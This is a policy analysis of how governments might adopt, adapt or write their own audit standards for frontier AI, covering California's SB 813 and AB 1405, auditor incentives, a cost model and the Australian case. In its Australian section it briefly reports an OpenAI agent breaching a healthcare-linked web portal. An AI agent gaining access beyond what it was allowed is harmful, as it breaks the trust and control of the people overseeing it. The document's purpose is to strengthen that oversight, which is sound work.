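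The language exercise shows that a small institute can contribute knowledge of local languages. A safety filter that works in English may fail in Kiswahili, and a Kenyan tester is more likely to notice than most people in California. Joint tests also reveal differences between the testers. If two institutes get different scores from the same model, they can find out whether one gave it more attempts or graded more strictly.

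These exercises examined models that were already public, so they did little to solve the problem of early access. They also did not examine the companies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) reports that participants in an expert dialogue generally agreed on the need for independent evaluators beyond the government institutes.

A group of countries could organise auditors through a shared list. An auditor would apply once, and assessors from two countries would check its skills, finances and ties to developers. Every country in the group could then use that auditor, and any country could remove the auditor from its own list if it gave the others its reasons. California's new register of auditors could be a starting point, although a foreign government would still have to find out what the state checks.

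The EU has gone furthest in giving a pool of experts legal power. In June 2026 it established a scientific panel under the AI Act with 60 members and at most three from any one country, TNW reports. If the panel finds that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can issue an alert that allows the Commission to use its investigative powers. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. Latvia could not recruit 60 such experts on its own, but it benefits from the panel's findings. Countries outside the EU would need a treaty, or matching clauses in their national laws, to get the same effect.

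The sums are modest. If ten countries each contributed $1 million a year and two specialists, they would have 20 specialists and about as much money as the American centre. Computing for five investigations on the scale of METR's would cost $2 million of that, so the group could pay for its own computing and refuse free credits from the company it was investigating.

### Which tasks to share and which to keep

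Governments can share the work of producing evidence, since a test of a model's hacking ability gives the same information in Oslo as in Nairobi. Decisions about what to do with the evidence depend on national law and on what voters will accept, so each government has to make its own. The joint audit programme for medical devices divides the work in much the same way.

| Task | Where to do it | Reason |
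|---|---|---|
| Designing tests for dangerous capabilities | Shared | Few people can do it, and the models are the same everywhere |
| Running the tests and paying for computing | Shared, with a second team repeating a sample | Saves money, but one team's mistake would affect every country |
| Testing in local languages and on local systems | At home, with shared results | Outsiders lack the knowledge |
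| Checking auditors' skills and independence | Shared | An auditor's ties to a developer are the same in every country |
| Excluding an auditor | At home | A country must be able to act when the others disagree |
| Demanding records from a developer | At home, with coordinated requests | Needs national law or, in the EU, a common one |
| Deciding how much risk to accept | At home | Voters can hold their own government responsible |
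| Restricting a model or fining a developer | At home | Needs courts and officials with legal authority |

A jurisdiction should also have its own staff read the reports critically, even though this takes technical skill. A minister deciding whether to restrict a model needs advice from someone who works for that government and can explain why an auditor's conclusion is weak. A team of about five might be enough for a small country: two people who have tested models, an experienced auditor, a security specialist and a lawyer. The team could borrow other specialists from the pool when needed.

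A government could cheaply test whether its team is good enough at reviewing audit reports by asking a partner country to write a realistic one with several hidden faults. These could include a hacking test that counts a model's refusal to hack as inability to hack, and a certificate that leaves out the company's most capable model. If the team approves the report, the government should fix the problem before it relies on a real one.

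## Writing standards at home

A government with enough specialists and enough power over developers can write its own audit standards. This takes longer than borrowing existing ones, but it lets the government decide what auditors have to look for.

### When a government has reason to write its own

The simplest reason for a government to write its own standard is that no existing one covers the risk. For example, developers use AI for a growing share of their own research, and a model might one day design its successor without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. People could then lose track of what the newest model can do. The EU code of practice covers loss of control, but neither it nor ISO/IEC 42001 limits how much research a developer may hand over to a model. A government that wanted auditors to check such a limit would have to write it first.

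A new standard is useful only if developers cannot ignore it. According to California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California. The state can sue them in its own courts. Small countries usually lack that kind of power, and a government that has it could also use it to enforce a standard adopted from elsewhere.

Governments may also refuse to let outsiders decide how much risk their citizens bear. A country that adopts an outside standard with a pass mark also accepts someone else's judgment of how much risk is acceptable. California law, for example, defines a catastrophic risk partly by the damage a single event could do, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in theft or property damage, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. An auditor can try to estimate how likely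 a model is to help cause such an event, but no test can show whether the threshold should be 50 deaths or ten, or whether a one-in-10,000 chance per year is acceptable.

These reasons apply mostly to the criteria, so a government can write those at home and still borrow the engagement standards.

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that would have required yearly audits from January 2026. In his veto letter, he accepted that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, but only if it was based on evidence (quoted in Mehta Stein and Harris, 2025, *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability*). The experts he then appointed saw value in common standards across jurisdictions because these reduce the burden on developers. They also wrote that states have a "fundamental obligation to their citizens to keep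 them safe" (quoted in Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*).

### The standards commission that California dropped

SB 813, the state's law on independent verification organizations (IVOs), began as a plan for private certification. In the version in CalMatters' record of the bill, the attorney general would have designated private bodies for three years at a time. Each body would have certified AI models under its own plan for limiting risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise.

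By June 2026 the bill instead proposed a public body, the California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, to write standards for AI auditors. According to an Assembly committee's July analysis of SB 813, there would have been a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an advanced standard for systems that went well beyond it. Outside experts could have submitted drafts of the advanced standards.

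The commission would have had seven members: two from AI businesses, one large and one small, an academic with experience in AI safety research, one representative each of civil society and workers, the president of the state accountancy board, and the attorney general. The president and the attorney general could have sent someone in their place. No seat other than the academic's required experience in AI safety research.

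The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could judge technical standards for every field that uses AI, from health care to electricity grids. Established standards bodies, it argued, bring together thousands of experts over many years. This is a fair concern about capacity but a weaker argument against having a commission, since the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, has a board of five and relies on hundreds of staff for most of its technical work. The committee similarly suggested adding staff or working groups to draft standards for the commission to approve.

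TechNet, a technology trade group, objected to having a state standard at all. It pointed to separate plans in Ohio and Connecticut and warned that developers could face several technically incompatible sets of "best practices".

The final bill did not include the commission. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 31 votes to 7, and on 30 August it approved the final text by 37 to 0. The bill had clearly become easier to support, though the votes do not prove that the trade groups got the commission removed. The change also left California without the body that would have decided what counts as an adequate dangerous-capability test.

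### What SB 813 and AB 1405 require

Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026. Under the enacted SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency decides which auditors qualify as IVOs. Each applicant must propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use. For example, an applicant might propose a hacking test with 40 exercises and ten attempts at each. The agency would judge whether the applicant is competent, but the state would not set the number of attempts.

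According to the text in GovBuddy, the agency must consider existing standards from public authorities, auditing bodies and AI companies when writing its criteria for IVOs. It must align the criteria with existing audit standards "to the extent practicable" and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also draw up procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, on grounds that include conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

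SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO. Its main incentive to do so is a clause on lawsuits that makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. This is much weaker than the presumption of reasonable care in the first version. The clause could also hurt a developer that ignored a flaw found in an audit, because the audit would then help the injured person's case.

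The companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. It covers anyone who audits the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. The text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires registered auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" that suit the system, as far as such standards are available. No widely recognised standard specifies how many attempts a model should get in a hacking test, so under that condition an auditor could accept a test that allowed only one attempt.

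AB 1405 requires the auditor to describe the audit's limits, including any material gaps in the evidence or access. But the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years. Outsiders will learn more from the register, where the agency must publish each auditor's operating procedure, apart from trade secrets. The procedure must list the standards the auditor uses and explain the basis for any claims it makes about their accuracy. Readers could then compare auditors' methods and see which standards are becoming common, at very little cost to the state.

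AB 1405 treats licensed accountants differently. Those who follow the attestation standards and code of conduct of their professional body, the AICPA, count as meeting its rules on independence and competence. They also count as meeting its rules on report content if their reports address the required subjects. California has therefore adopted a private body's engagement standards in its own law. The reference to those standards is undated, so it is debatable whether later AICPA revisions apply automatically. The AICPA code requires professional competence in general terms but does not specify what an accountant must know to judge a hacking test.

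The rules for moving between auditors and developers became weaker as the bill advanced. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version only bars individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, so they could apply to the developer as soon as it ends. In the other direction, a 12-month gap remains for people who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

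The law doesn't provide for routine inspections, so oversight depends mostly on complaints. The agency may investigate when somebody reports a violation, and it can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. An auditor who always accepts a single attempt at each exercise could go unnoticed for years if the developer is satisfied and no employee complains.

### Which dates apply

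Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 brought some of the deadlines forward. It sets 1 May 2027 for the IVO criteria and 1 December 2027 for the auditor register. Summaries differ on the new dates. Mondaq, for example, gives both dates for the register.

| Step | Date in the statute | Date in the order | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations for stronger laws | None | 16 November 2026 | Complete |
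| Application requirements and criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 | Law, with an earlier deadline |
| Register of AI auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 | Law, with an earlier deadline |
| Ban on covered audits by unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | No change | Law |
| State baseline standards and compulsory verification | None | None | Proposal |

The order can speed up the agency's work, but it cannot change when the ban takes effect, so registration will be voluntary for about 13 months. Both 2027 deadlines fall after Newsom leaves office, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, could withdraw the order. The later dates in the statutes would then apply again.

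### What the November 2026 report proposes

The order also asked the Government Operations Agency how California could strengthen its AI laws. One option was to have developers' safety frameworks independently verified against standards that an IVO considered adequate, so a private auditor would have decided how strict the standards should be.

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, gives that decision to the state. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous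 AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency.

Suppose California required developers to show that a model cannot carry out a catastrophic cyberattack for a well-equipped criminal group. An IVO would choose exercises that resemble such an attack, decide how many attempts the model gets, and run them with the tools such a group would use. If attackers found a better tool, the IVO could add it to the test the next day without waiting for the state to amend its requirement. The regulator would see the full results and could withdraw the licence of an IVO whose test was too easy.

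The proposed standards would refer to national and international ones, so the state would not have to write everything from scratch. If it listed its changes to a borrowed text, the resulting standard could even count as a modified adoption.

It is less clear who would have to comply. The governor's announcement refers to all AI companies, while UA.News describes requirements for major developers of advanced models. The narrower version makes much more sense, because a small firm that builds a tool for reading invoices could not afford continuous testing for catastrophic risks, and requiring it would be hard to justify.

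Another proposal would let state officials order an immediate shutdown if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The developer could challenge the order in court. Audit quality would then matter more, because officials might rely on an auditor's finding to shut down a model, and the developer's lawyers would question every step of the test.

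None of these proposals is binding, and legislators cannot introduce bills before 7 December 2026. CalMatters reports that Becerra promised to work quickly with legislators on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". That statement does not mention audit standards, which may be a lower priority.

### A market of private regulators

The approach in the November report resembles the regulatory market that Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on the report. Under the 2023 proposal, the government would decide which outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. The private regulators would write the detailed rules and tests and compete to find better and cheaper methods. The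 government would monitor the results and could withdraw a regulator's licence.

The design suits AI because elected politicians choose how much risk to accept, while specialists write tests that can change as quickly as the models do. The specialists can also earn private-sector salaries, which few public agencies can match.

But developers might choose the regulator that scrutinises them least. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that competing auditors would favour speed and low cost over safety. Like Caroline Siegel-Singh, he compares them to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash, which lost business if their ratings were too strict. The government certified those agencies, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival.

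Scholl mainly criticizes a voluntary version from Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, in which developers join in return for partial protection from lawsuits. He adds that people who buy buildings usually want strict fire codes because they would suffer in a fire, but a company that buys an AI system may prefer lax oversight because most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

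An auditor could have a strong financial incentive to be lax. Suppose it earns $1 million a year from a developer and holds a state licence worth $5 million. If it insists on ten attempts at each hacking exercise, there is a 50% chance that the developer will switch to a rival auditor, an expected loss of $500,000. If it accepts one attempt, there is a 5% chance that the state will find out and withdraw the licence, an expected loss of $250,000, so the lax audit pays better. If the state repeated enough tests to raise the chance of discovery to 20%, the expected loss from the lax audit would be $1 million, and the strict audit would pay better.

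Another weakness is that the government cannot easily judge private regulators by results when the outcome it fears is rare. Suppose developers under a bad regulator have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and developers under a good one have a 0.1% chance. After five years, the bad regulator would still have a 95% chance of a clean record. The government would therefore have to examine the regulators' tests and files, which requires more expertise than counting accidents.

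### Assigned auditors, pooled fees and lost licences

The November report suggests that California consider having state officials assign auditors to developers. A strict auditor would then no longer lose a client to a lax one. Scholl replies that assigning auditors at random removes the competition that was supposed to produce better tests.

That is true of purely random assignment, but officials could give more work to auditors who perform better. For example, they could hide known flaws in a practice model and see which auditors find them. Auditors would then compete for the state's approval instead of the developers'. The state would need staff who can design such trials, and it would have to guard against auditors who prepare only for them.

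A common pool for auditors' fees would address the payment problem, and Anthropic has proposed combining it with published standards and possibly licences for evaluators. But auditors would still depend on the laboratories for access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. A pool would not remove this pressure if the laboratories could still choose which auditors get access.

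The November report also proposes a surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing service, so the surcharge would make audits more expensive without making auditors more independent, unless auditors could run their tests on CalCompute.

Withdrawing a licence is the harshest penalty, but governments may hesitate to use it. Scholl notes that they have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would remain. Frontier AI auditing would have the same problem from the start. If California had three licensed IVOs and withdrew one's licence, the other two would have to take on its work, probably mid-audit. Smaller penalties would be more believable, such as a fine, a ban on new clients or a requirement that a second team repeat the work.

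Together, these measures answer much of Scholl's objection. Assigning auditors matters most because it removes their reason to be lenient, while withdrawing licences works only if the state detects leniency. California's enacted laws don't provide for assigned auditors or pooled fees.

### The federal alternatives

Newsom called for strong national regulation when he signed SB 813 and AB 1405, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Congress could provide it through a system like the one in the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a discussion draft in June 2026.

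According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the draft would put CAISI, the federal centre that tests frontier models, in charge of licensing IVOs. CAISI would set their qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice, and could suspend or revoke their licences. Every large frontier developer would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it prompt access to unredacted documents, records and staff.

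The IVO would verify compliance with the act and also judge whether the developer's safety framework was adequate, so a company could not get a clean report just by following a weak framework. CAISI would review the results and could refer a case to the attorney general. But the draft would make CAISI's standards for evaluating AI security voluntary. Unless the act contained detailed criteria, IVOs would still have to decide what counts as adequate.

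Under the voluntary White House accord, by contrast, the six companies promised outside audits, stronger internal controls and board committees, according to the Associated Press. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes this federal approach as favouring self-regulation over government oversight. No public body has to approve the auditors. A company that dismissed its auditor after a bad report would break its promise, but the accord would give nobody a legal right to enforce that promise.

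| | California's enacted laws | California's November proposals | Great American AI Act draft | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria | The legislature, with developers writing their own safety frameworks | The state | Congress, with voluntary standards from CAISI | The companies |
| Who sets the rules for auditors | The legislature and a state agency | The state | CAISI | Nobody in government |
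| Who approves auditors | A state agency | The state | CAISI | Nobody in government |
| Must a frontier developer have a safety audit? | No | Yes | Yes, twice a year | Only by voluntary promise |

The accord came into effect much faster than a law would have, and it may give auditors useful practice. Its promises also cover companies anywhere in the United States. But it lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the decision a government has the strongest reason to make itself.

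The accord cannot override state law, so its signatories will still have to comply with the Illinois audit duty from 2028. An act of Congress could override state law. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. If a future act created federal licences and barred state ones, California's criteria for IVOs would lose their legal effect. If it created federal licences but let states add their own rules, an auditor might need both a federal licence and a place on California's register.

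California can reduce this risk by writing criteria that a federal agency could easily adopt. The auditors it trains would still be useful even if Congress later replaced its rules.

### What drafting at home costs

The most obvious drawback is delay. If SB 1047 had become law, California's first yearly audits would have begun in 2026. Its successor, SB 53, originally required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement "to address opposition concerns", according to an analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. At the end of 2026, California law still does not require frontier developers to get a safety audit.

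If California's legislature passed the November proposals in 2027, the law would normally take effect in January 2028. The state might need a year to write the standards, and auditors another six months to turn them into tests. By this rough estimate, the first audits under California's own standards would begin in mid-2029, about 18 months after those in Illinois. The state could start audits sooner by using borrowed standards in the meantime.

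Shortcuts in drafting carry legal risks. California agencies generally have to give public notice of a new regulation, allow at least 45 days for comments and submit the text for legal review. They generally may not enforce a criterion that applies to everyone unless it has gone through this process or is exempt. The Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill for a standards commission did not specify whether its standards would have to follow that procedure. The enacted SB 813 doesn't settle the question for the IVO criteria either. The order gives the agency about seven and a half months to finish the criteria. If the agency skips a step, an auditor who fails to qualify might challenge them in court.

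Companies also have many chances to lobby against a standard written at home. They can oppose the bill, join the working groups, comment on the draft and lobby again whenever the agency revises it. International standards bodies face lobbying too, but one country's trade associations usually have less influence there. The removal of the audit requirement from SB 53 is clear evidence that opposition can change the result. The removal of the commission from SB 813 is weaker evidence, because some objections to the commission were reasonable.

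The state will still need the companies' experts, who often change jobs. By the time the Carnegie Endowment published the report Ziosi co-wrote, one of the other writers worked at California's emergency services office, another had joined Anthropic, and an adviser had joined OpenAI. These moves are not evidence of misconduct, but people who help write a standard may soon work for a company that has to follow it. Publishing all drafts and comments would let outsiders see who asked for each change.

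Another drawback is that auditors' duties can conflict. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents that support their results for ten years, while the Illinois law lets developers restrict copying and note-taking. An auditor who did one audit for both states could have trouble obeying the California rule. Keeping the documents in a sealed file at the developer's office might solve the problem, but only if California accepts that an auditor has "retained" a file that the developer stores.

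Conflicts can also arise within a state. The California Board of Accountancy warned that an early version of AB 1405 would lead to inconsistent audits and overlapping supervision, according to a bill analysis in the California Legislature's *AB 1405*. The enacted law reduces the overlap by leaving investigations of accountants to the board. But Newsom also signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots. In the version the committee described in July, the attorney general would have set professional standards for those auditors. A large company offering both a frontier model and a companion chatbot could then have needed audits under two sets of state rules.

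Standards need upkeep for as long as they are in use. The bill for a standards commission first required a review of every standard at least once a year. The committee changed this to "regularly" so that the commission would not be constantly reviewing standards, and the enacted SB 813 uses the same word for the IVO criteria. This wording reduces the workload of a small staff, but it also allows outdated criteria to remain in place, as some of the PCAOB's temporary standards did for more than 20 years.

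The amount of work depends on how detailed the state's standards are. Suppose California specified 20 dangerous-capability tests and reviewed each one twice a year, and each review took a specialist one month. The reviews would take 40 months of work a year, or more than three full-time specialists, not counting the time to write new tests. If the state instead specified a few outcomes and left the tests to licensed auditors, it could spend most of that time checking whether the auditors' tests were good enough.

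## A worked comparison of the routes for three jurisdictions

A government can choose a route separately for each part of its audit regime, asking the same five questions about the criteria, the engagement standards, the auditor requirements and the oversight. The answers will often differ, because accountants have had rules on evidence for decades, while nobody has settled how to test a model for loss of control.

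### Five questions for each layer

| Question | What to do if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does a usable standard exist? | Write one, or share the drafting with other governments |
| Does it cover the local risk? | Adapt it by adding what is missing |
| Can it be in force by the deadline? | Use the nearest existing text as an interim standard with an expiry date |
| Will other jurisdictions accept the result? | Move local requirements into a separate supplement and restore anything deleted |
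| Can the jurisdiction supervise it? | Rely on a foreign or joint supervisor, or require less |

If all five answers are yes, the government should adopt the standard unchanged.

A standard is usable if auditors could start work with it immediately. A simple test is to have two audit teams plan the same audit from the text and compare their plans. Developers' own safety frameworks would often be unsuitable as audit criteria. Developers told British MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the Society for Computers & Law reports that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. An auditor using those frameworks could pass a model at one company and fail an identical model at another.

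Existing texts may also miss a risk that a particular government worries about. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Bogen co-wrote a September paper noting that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. A government could add those harms to its frontier audits, but a separate law may work better. For example, whether a hiring tool discriminates often depends on how an employer uses it, and an auditor at the developer's office cannot see that.

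The deadline question is about when the first working audit happens, not when a standard becomes law. A parliament might adopt a standard within a month and then wait more than a year for auditors who can apply it.

The last two questions can change an earlier answer. Suppose a country adds a loss-of-control test because the borrowed standard lacks one, then discovers that nobody on its staff can judge the results. It should find a foreign institute to review the test before making it compulsory.

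### A simple cost model

The five questions don't show how much delay a better standard is worth. The following model does so roughly. It is the author's own illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Over T years,

cost = dL + (T − d)(g + a) + K

Here d is the number of years before audits work, and L is the yearly loss without them. Once audits work, g is the yearly loss from what the standard misses, and a is the yearly cost of duplicate audits. K is the cost of drafting and upkeep over the whole period.

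Suppose T is 5 and L is 100. An adopted standard works after half a year (d = 0.5) but misses a lot (g = 60). A standard written at home takes two and a half years (d = 2.5) and misses much less (g = 20), but causes some duplicate audits (a = 10). Adapting falls in between, with d = 1, g = 40 and a = 5. A government can also adopt a standard first and replace it with its own at year 2.5.

| Route | Before audits work | After audits begin | Drafting and upkeep | Total |
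|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 4.5 × 60 = 270 | 5 | 325 |
| Adapt | 1 × 100 = 100 | 4 × (40 + 5) = 180 | 15 | 295 |
| Write | 2.5 × 100 = 250 | 2.5 × (20 + 10) = 75 | 30 | 355 |
| Adopt, then replace at year 2.5 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 2 × 60 + 2.5 × (20 + 10) = 195 | 35 | 280 |
| The same, but the replacement never arrives | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 4.5 × 60 = 270 | 35 | 355 |

Every route costs less than having no audits, which would cost 500. Writing standards costs 195 less than adopting them after audits begin, but 200 more in delay and 25 more in drafting.

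Adopting a standard first and replacing it later is the cheapest route if the replacement arrives. If it never does, the government has paid for drafting and got nothing for it. That is a real danger, since some of the PCAOB's interim standards lasted 23 years. With these numbers, planning a replacement is worthwhile if it has at least a 40% chance of succeeding on time. A replacement that arrives as late as year 4 still costs no more than keeping the adopted standard permanently.

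### When the ranking changes

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Adopt | Write | Adopt, then replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 325 | 355 | 280 |
| The adopted standard misses less (g = 40) | 235 | 355 | 240 |
| The adopted standard misses more (g = 80) | 415 | 355 | 320 |
| The home-written standard is ready after 1.5 years | 325 | 285 | 250 |
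| The home-written standard is ready after 3.5 years | 325 | 425 | 310 |
| Audits under the adopted standard start after 1.5 years | 365 | 355 | 320 |

Adopting a standard permanently costs 55 + 4.5g, which is less than writing one as long as the adopted standard misses less than two-thirds of the loss. Replacing it is worthwhile only if g is above 42, so a government that finds a fairly good standard should keep it.

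Writing a standard costs 180 + 70d, so each extra month of drafting adds almost 6. Writing a standard beats adopting one permanently only if audits under the new standard begin within about 25 months. Even a government determined to write its own standard should use an existing one in the meantime, unless its own can be in use in under seven and a half months or the existing one is almost useless.

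The last row covers the case where a shortage of auditors delays the start. Adopting then loses its main advantage, because having the text sooner would not shorten the delay.

The model also assumes that L stays the same every year, but the danger from frontier AI may well grow. If the yearly loss rose from 40 in the first year to 160 in the fifth, and each standard missed the same share of it as before, the totals would be 313 for adopting, 283 for writing and 232 for adopting then replacing. Rising losses make an early delay less damaging and a lasting gap more so. Krywko reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, so gaps may also widen. A home-written standard would have the same problem unless somebody kept revising it.

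The model compares average losses, so it treats a certain loss of 100 a year and a 1% yearly chance of losing 10,000 as the same, although a country might recover from the first and not the second. Waiting two more years for audits would add about two percentage points to the chance of the larger loss. That added risk is a reason to start early with a borrowed standard, but only if the standard covers the catastrophe. A standard that catches nine flaws in ten but misses loss of control could be worse than its average suggests.

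The model also leaves out the influence a government gains by writing a standard first. Ziosi et al. point out that California's SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. If every other jurisdiction immediately copied a new audit standard, duplicate audits would disappear and the cost of writing the standard would fall from 355 to 330. That is still slightly more than the cost of adopting one, so the main benefit of influence would be better audits elsewhere, which the model does not count. Copying would also spread any mistakes in the standard.

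The model also does not separate burdens by who bears them. The public bears most of L and g, developers pay for duplicate audits, and the government pays for drafting. A developer could therefore sincerely prefer a route that is worse for everyone else.

### A state that hosts frontier laboratories

California has legal power over many developers and has experts nearby, so it can write auditing criteria that a smaller jurisdiction could not enforce.

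It also has a risk that no usable criterion covers. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that, under the state agency's November proposals, companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share. He warns that companies might evade the cap by relabelling the work, so the law needs a careful definition of AI research. An auditor would have to know, for example, whether a model that repairs training software counts.

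For more familiar risks, the state can start from existing drafts. The November report cites Guidelight AI Standards with approval, and Wiblin considers Guidelight's work the best attempt so far at minimum safety and security standards. He is campaigning for the proposals, so the state should get an independent opinion from auditors who would have to use the text.

On the normal timetable, audits under new state standards might begin in mid-2029, which is the two-and-a-half-year delay in the model. Wiblin describes two ways to bring the law into force sooner. An urgency law takes effect on the day the governor signs it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. Democrats have enough seats for that, but Wiblin expects the higher threshold to make the strongest rules harder to pass. A law from a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the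 session ends.

If a special session brought the first audits forward by six months, writing a new standard would cost 320 in the model, while adopting an existing one and replacing it later would cost 265, so an interim standard would still be worth having. The safety chapter of the EU code could serve as interim criteria because it already covers cyberattacks and loss of control.

Wiblin reports that when Governor-elect Becerra welcomed the proposals, he mentioned standards and independent verification but not the cap on AI research. The legislature may therefore leave out the cap, which is the criterion the state most needs to write itself.

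| Layer | Choice for the host state | Fact that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Write them, with the EU chapter as an interim standard | Congress passes adequate criteria that override state law |
| Engagement standards | Adopt a dated edition of the American attestation standards, and require the access in AAL-2 | In trial audits, teams with the same evidence reach opposite conclusions, so the state has to write more detailed rules |
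| Auditor requirements | Adapt the AI Evaluator Forum's independence rules, adding a gap before auditors may join a developer | Too few teams qualify to audit every laboratory |
| Auditor oversight | Build a state inspectorate | A federal inspectorate opens, reads unredacted files and shares them with the state |

The state may already be close to a shortage of auditors, since Wiblin says there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth. In that case, it could temporarily shorten the required gap between jobs, which may let in useful experts. It should keep the ban on payments that depend on the result, because paying for a favorable result makes the audit worthless.

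Oversight is easiest for the host jurisdiction because the files are nearby. An inspector from Sacramento, about 90 minutes by car from the Bay Area, could read a sealed audit file at a developer's office and return the same day. A foreign inspector might need the US government's permission to read the same file.

Federal action is the most likely reason to change course. In *United States*, Tam describes several bipartisan proposals in Congress to require independent audits, none of which has become law. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI supports one of them, the FRONTIER Act, which would embed outside evaluators in the laboratories. If such a bill passes, California should check whether the federal criteria cover AI research by AI systems before giving up its own criteria.

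### A large market without laboratories

Australia is a rich market that developers want to sell in, but none of the leading laboratories are based there. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a web portal linked to the country's healthcare system, and the breach was not disclosed until September. A parliamentary committee then recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

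On 10 November the government announced that it would legislate "Australian AI Standards" and create a regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that frontier companies would have to allow independent evaluation, publish safety frameworks and report incidents quickly. The law firm notes that the government has not yet published a draft law, a start date or the threshold for deciding which companies are covered.

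Australia could take most of these standards from abroad. It could set its threshold at the American states' figure of 10²⁶ operations, which would cover largely the same companies and avoid disputes over borderline cases. The EU code's safety chapter could supply most of the criteria. Australia would still have to decide how much risk to accept, a question that Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put first in its list of gaps.

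To address the local risk, an auditor should also check whether the developer could detect an agent entering an Australian government system and how soon the developer would tell the government. Signatories of the White House accord agreed to publish, by 31 December 2026, a roadmap for controls that stop models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways, according to a White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). The roadmap may provide some of the evidence auditors need. An Australian supplement could have auditors test those controls without requiring a second set.

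Getting access will be harder than writing the supplement. The committee wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of companies training them in Australia. This condition gives Australia some leverage without a laboratory of its own, but none over a developer that trains elsewhere. A condition on selling to Australian customers would reach more companies.

According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee's final report also calls for embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", and suggests that a developer that trains its models abroad could comply by working with the international network of AI safety institutes or similar bodies. Australia would then not have to send its few experts to California. But the institutes mainly test models and have little experience of auditing companies, and Britain's institute briefly lost access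 to new models in September at Washington's request. The law should therefore specify what a developer must provide if the network is denied access.

Australia also has to wait for its own parliament to pass a law. If that delays the first audits under a borrowed standard to 1.5 years, adopting would cost 365. Writing would cost slightly less, at 355, provided that the drafters start now instead of waiting for the law. Adapting over the same 1.5 years would cost about 323, close to the 320 for adopting and then replacing. Adapting is the safer of these two because it doesn't depend on a second standard arriving later.

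| Layer | Choice for the large market | Fact that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Adapt the EU chapter, with local additions in a supplement | The EU revises the chapter to cover the same points, so Australia can adopt it unchanged |
| Engagement standards | Adopt ISAE 3000 | Most usable reports turn out to follow American attestation standards, so Australia should accept those too |
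| Auditor requirements | Adopt a list of approved auditors shared with other countries | An approved auditor turns out to have ties to a developer that the shared checks missed |
| Auditor oversight | Supervise auditors jointly, with a national regulator to enforce the results | Partner countries refuse to share unredacted files |

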